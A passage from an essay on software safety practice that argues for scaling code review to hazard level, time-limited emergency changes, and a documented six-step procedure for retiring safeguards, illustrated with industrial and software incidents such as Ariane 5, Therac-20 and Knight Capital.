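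The best rule is to match the review to the hazard. In the download service, a developer should be able to change the colour of a button without asking anyone. A change to the code that reads paths should need the owner's approval and have to pass the hostile tests. Removing the check should also need agreement from someone outside the team who has no deadline to meet. Similarly, OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the company's own development rules "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

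This works only if somebody judges the hazard correctly before the review. The OpenSSH commit looked like a minor improvement to logging. It is safer to decide based on which files a change touches, or which hazard log entries it matches, than on how important the change seems to its author.

Emergency changes also need a review procedure, though a shorter one. The Flixborough pipe and AIChE's tubing were both rushed jobs, and Knight Capital's engineers spread their fault to seven more servers while trying to stop it. One person on duty could be allowed to approve an urgent change immediately, provided the change expires after a few days unless someone reviews it properly. The expiry date matters because people forget about temporary changes once the emergency is over.

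### Retiring a safeguard

The other objection is that these rules will preserve safeguards nobody needs, which can be dangerous. On Ariane 5, a safeguard that shut down a navigation unit after an error helped to destroy the rocket. Old checks also make code harder to understand, so developers are more likely to break the ones still needed.

A team therefore needs an accepted way to remove a safeguard, or people will remove it unofficially:

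1. Write down which hazard the safeguard controlled and why that hazard is gone or has another control.
2. Leave the safeguard in place for a while and record every time it acts.
3. Investigate each of those occasions, including any that look like a nuisance.
4. Switch it off where a failure would do little harm, and send the system the inputs it used to stop.
5. Get approval from the owner and from someone outside the team.
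6. Mark the entry in the hazard log as retired, with the reason and anything that would justify bringing the safeguard back.

The recording stage is meant to find masked hazards, like the one that blew fuses on the Therac-20. After fixing the rounding error, Anthropic's engineers could have left their workaround running and checked whether it still changed any results. That might have exposed the second fault, although this fault appeared only under certain conditions.

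A lack of recorded events proves little if the safeguard is meant for rare ones. The team then has to rely on its reasons for thinking the hazard is gone, and on tests that try to cause it. If nobody knows what the safeguard was for, the team can limit how long it investigates, based on the severity of the worst plausible result. An afternoon is enough for an odd line in a report generator, but a safeguard in a radiotherapy machine should stay until someone can explain it.

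The last step would have given Linux's developers the reminder they lacked to restore the Dirty COW fix.
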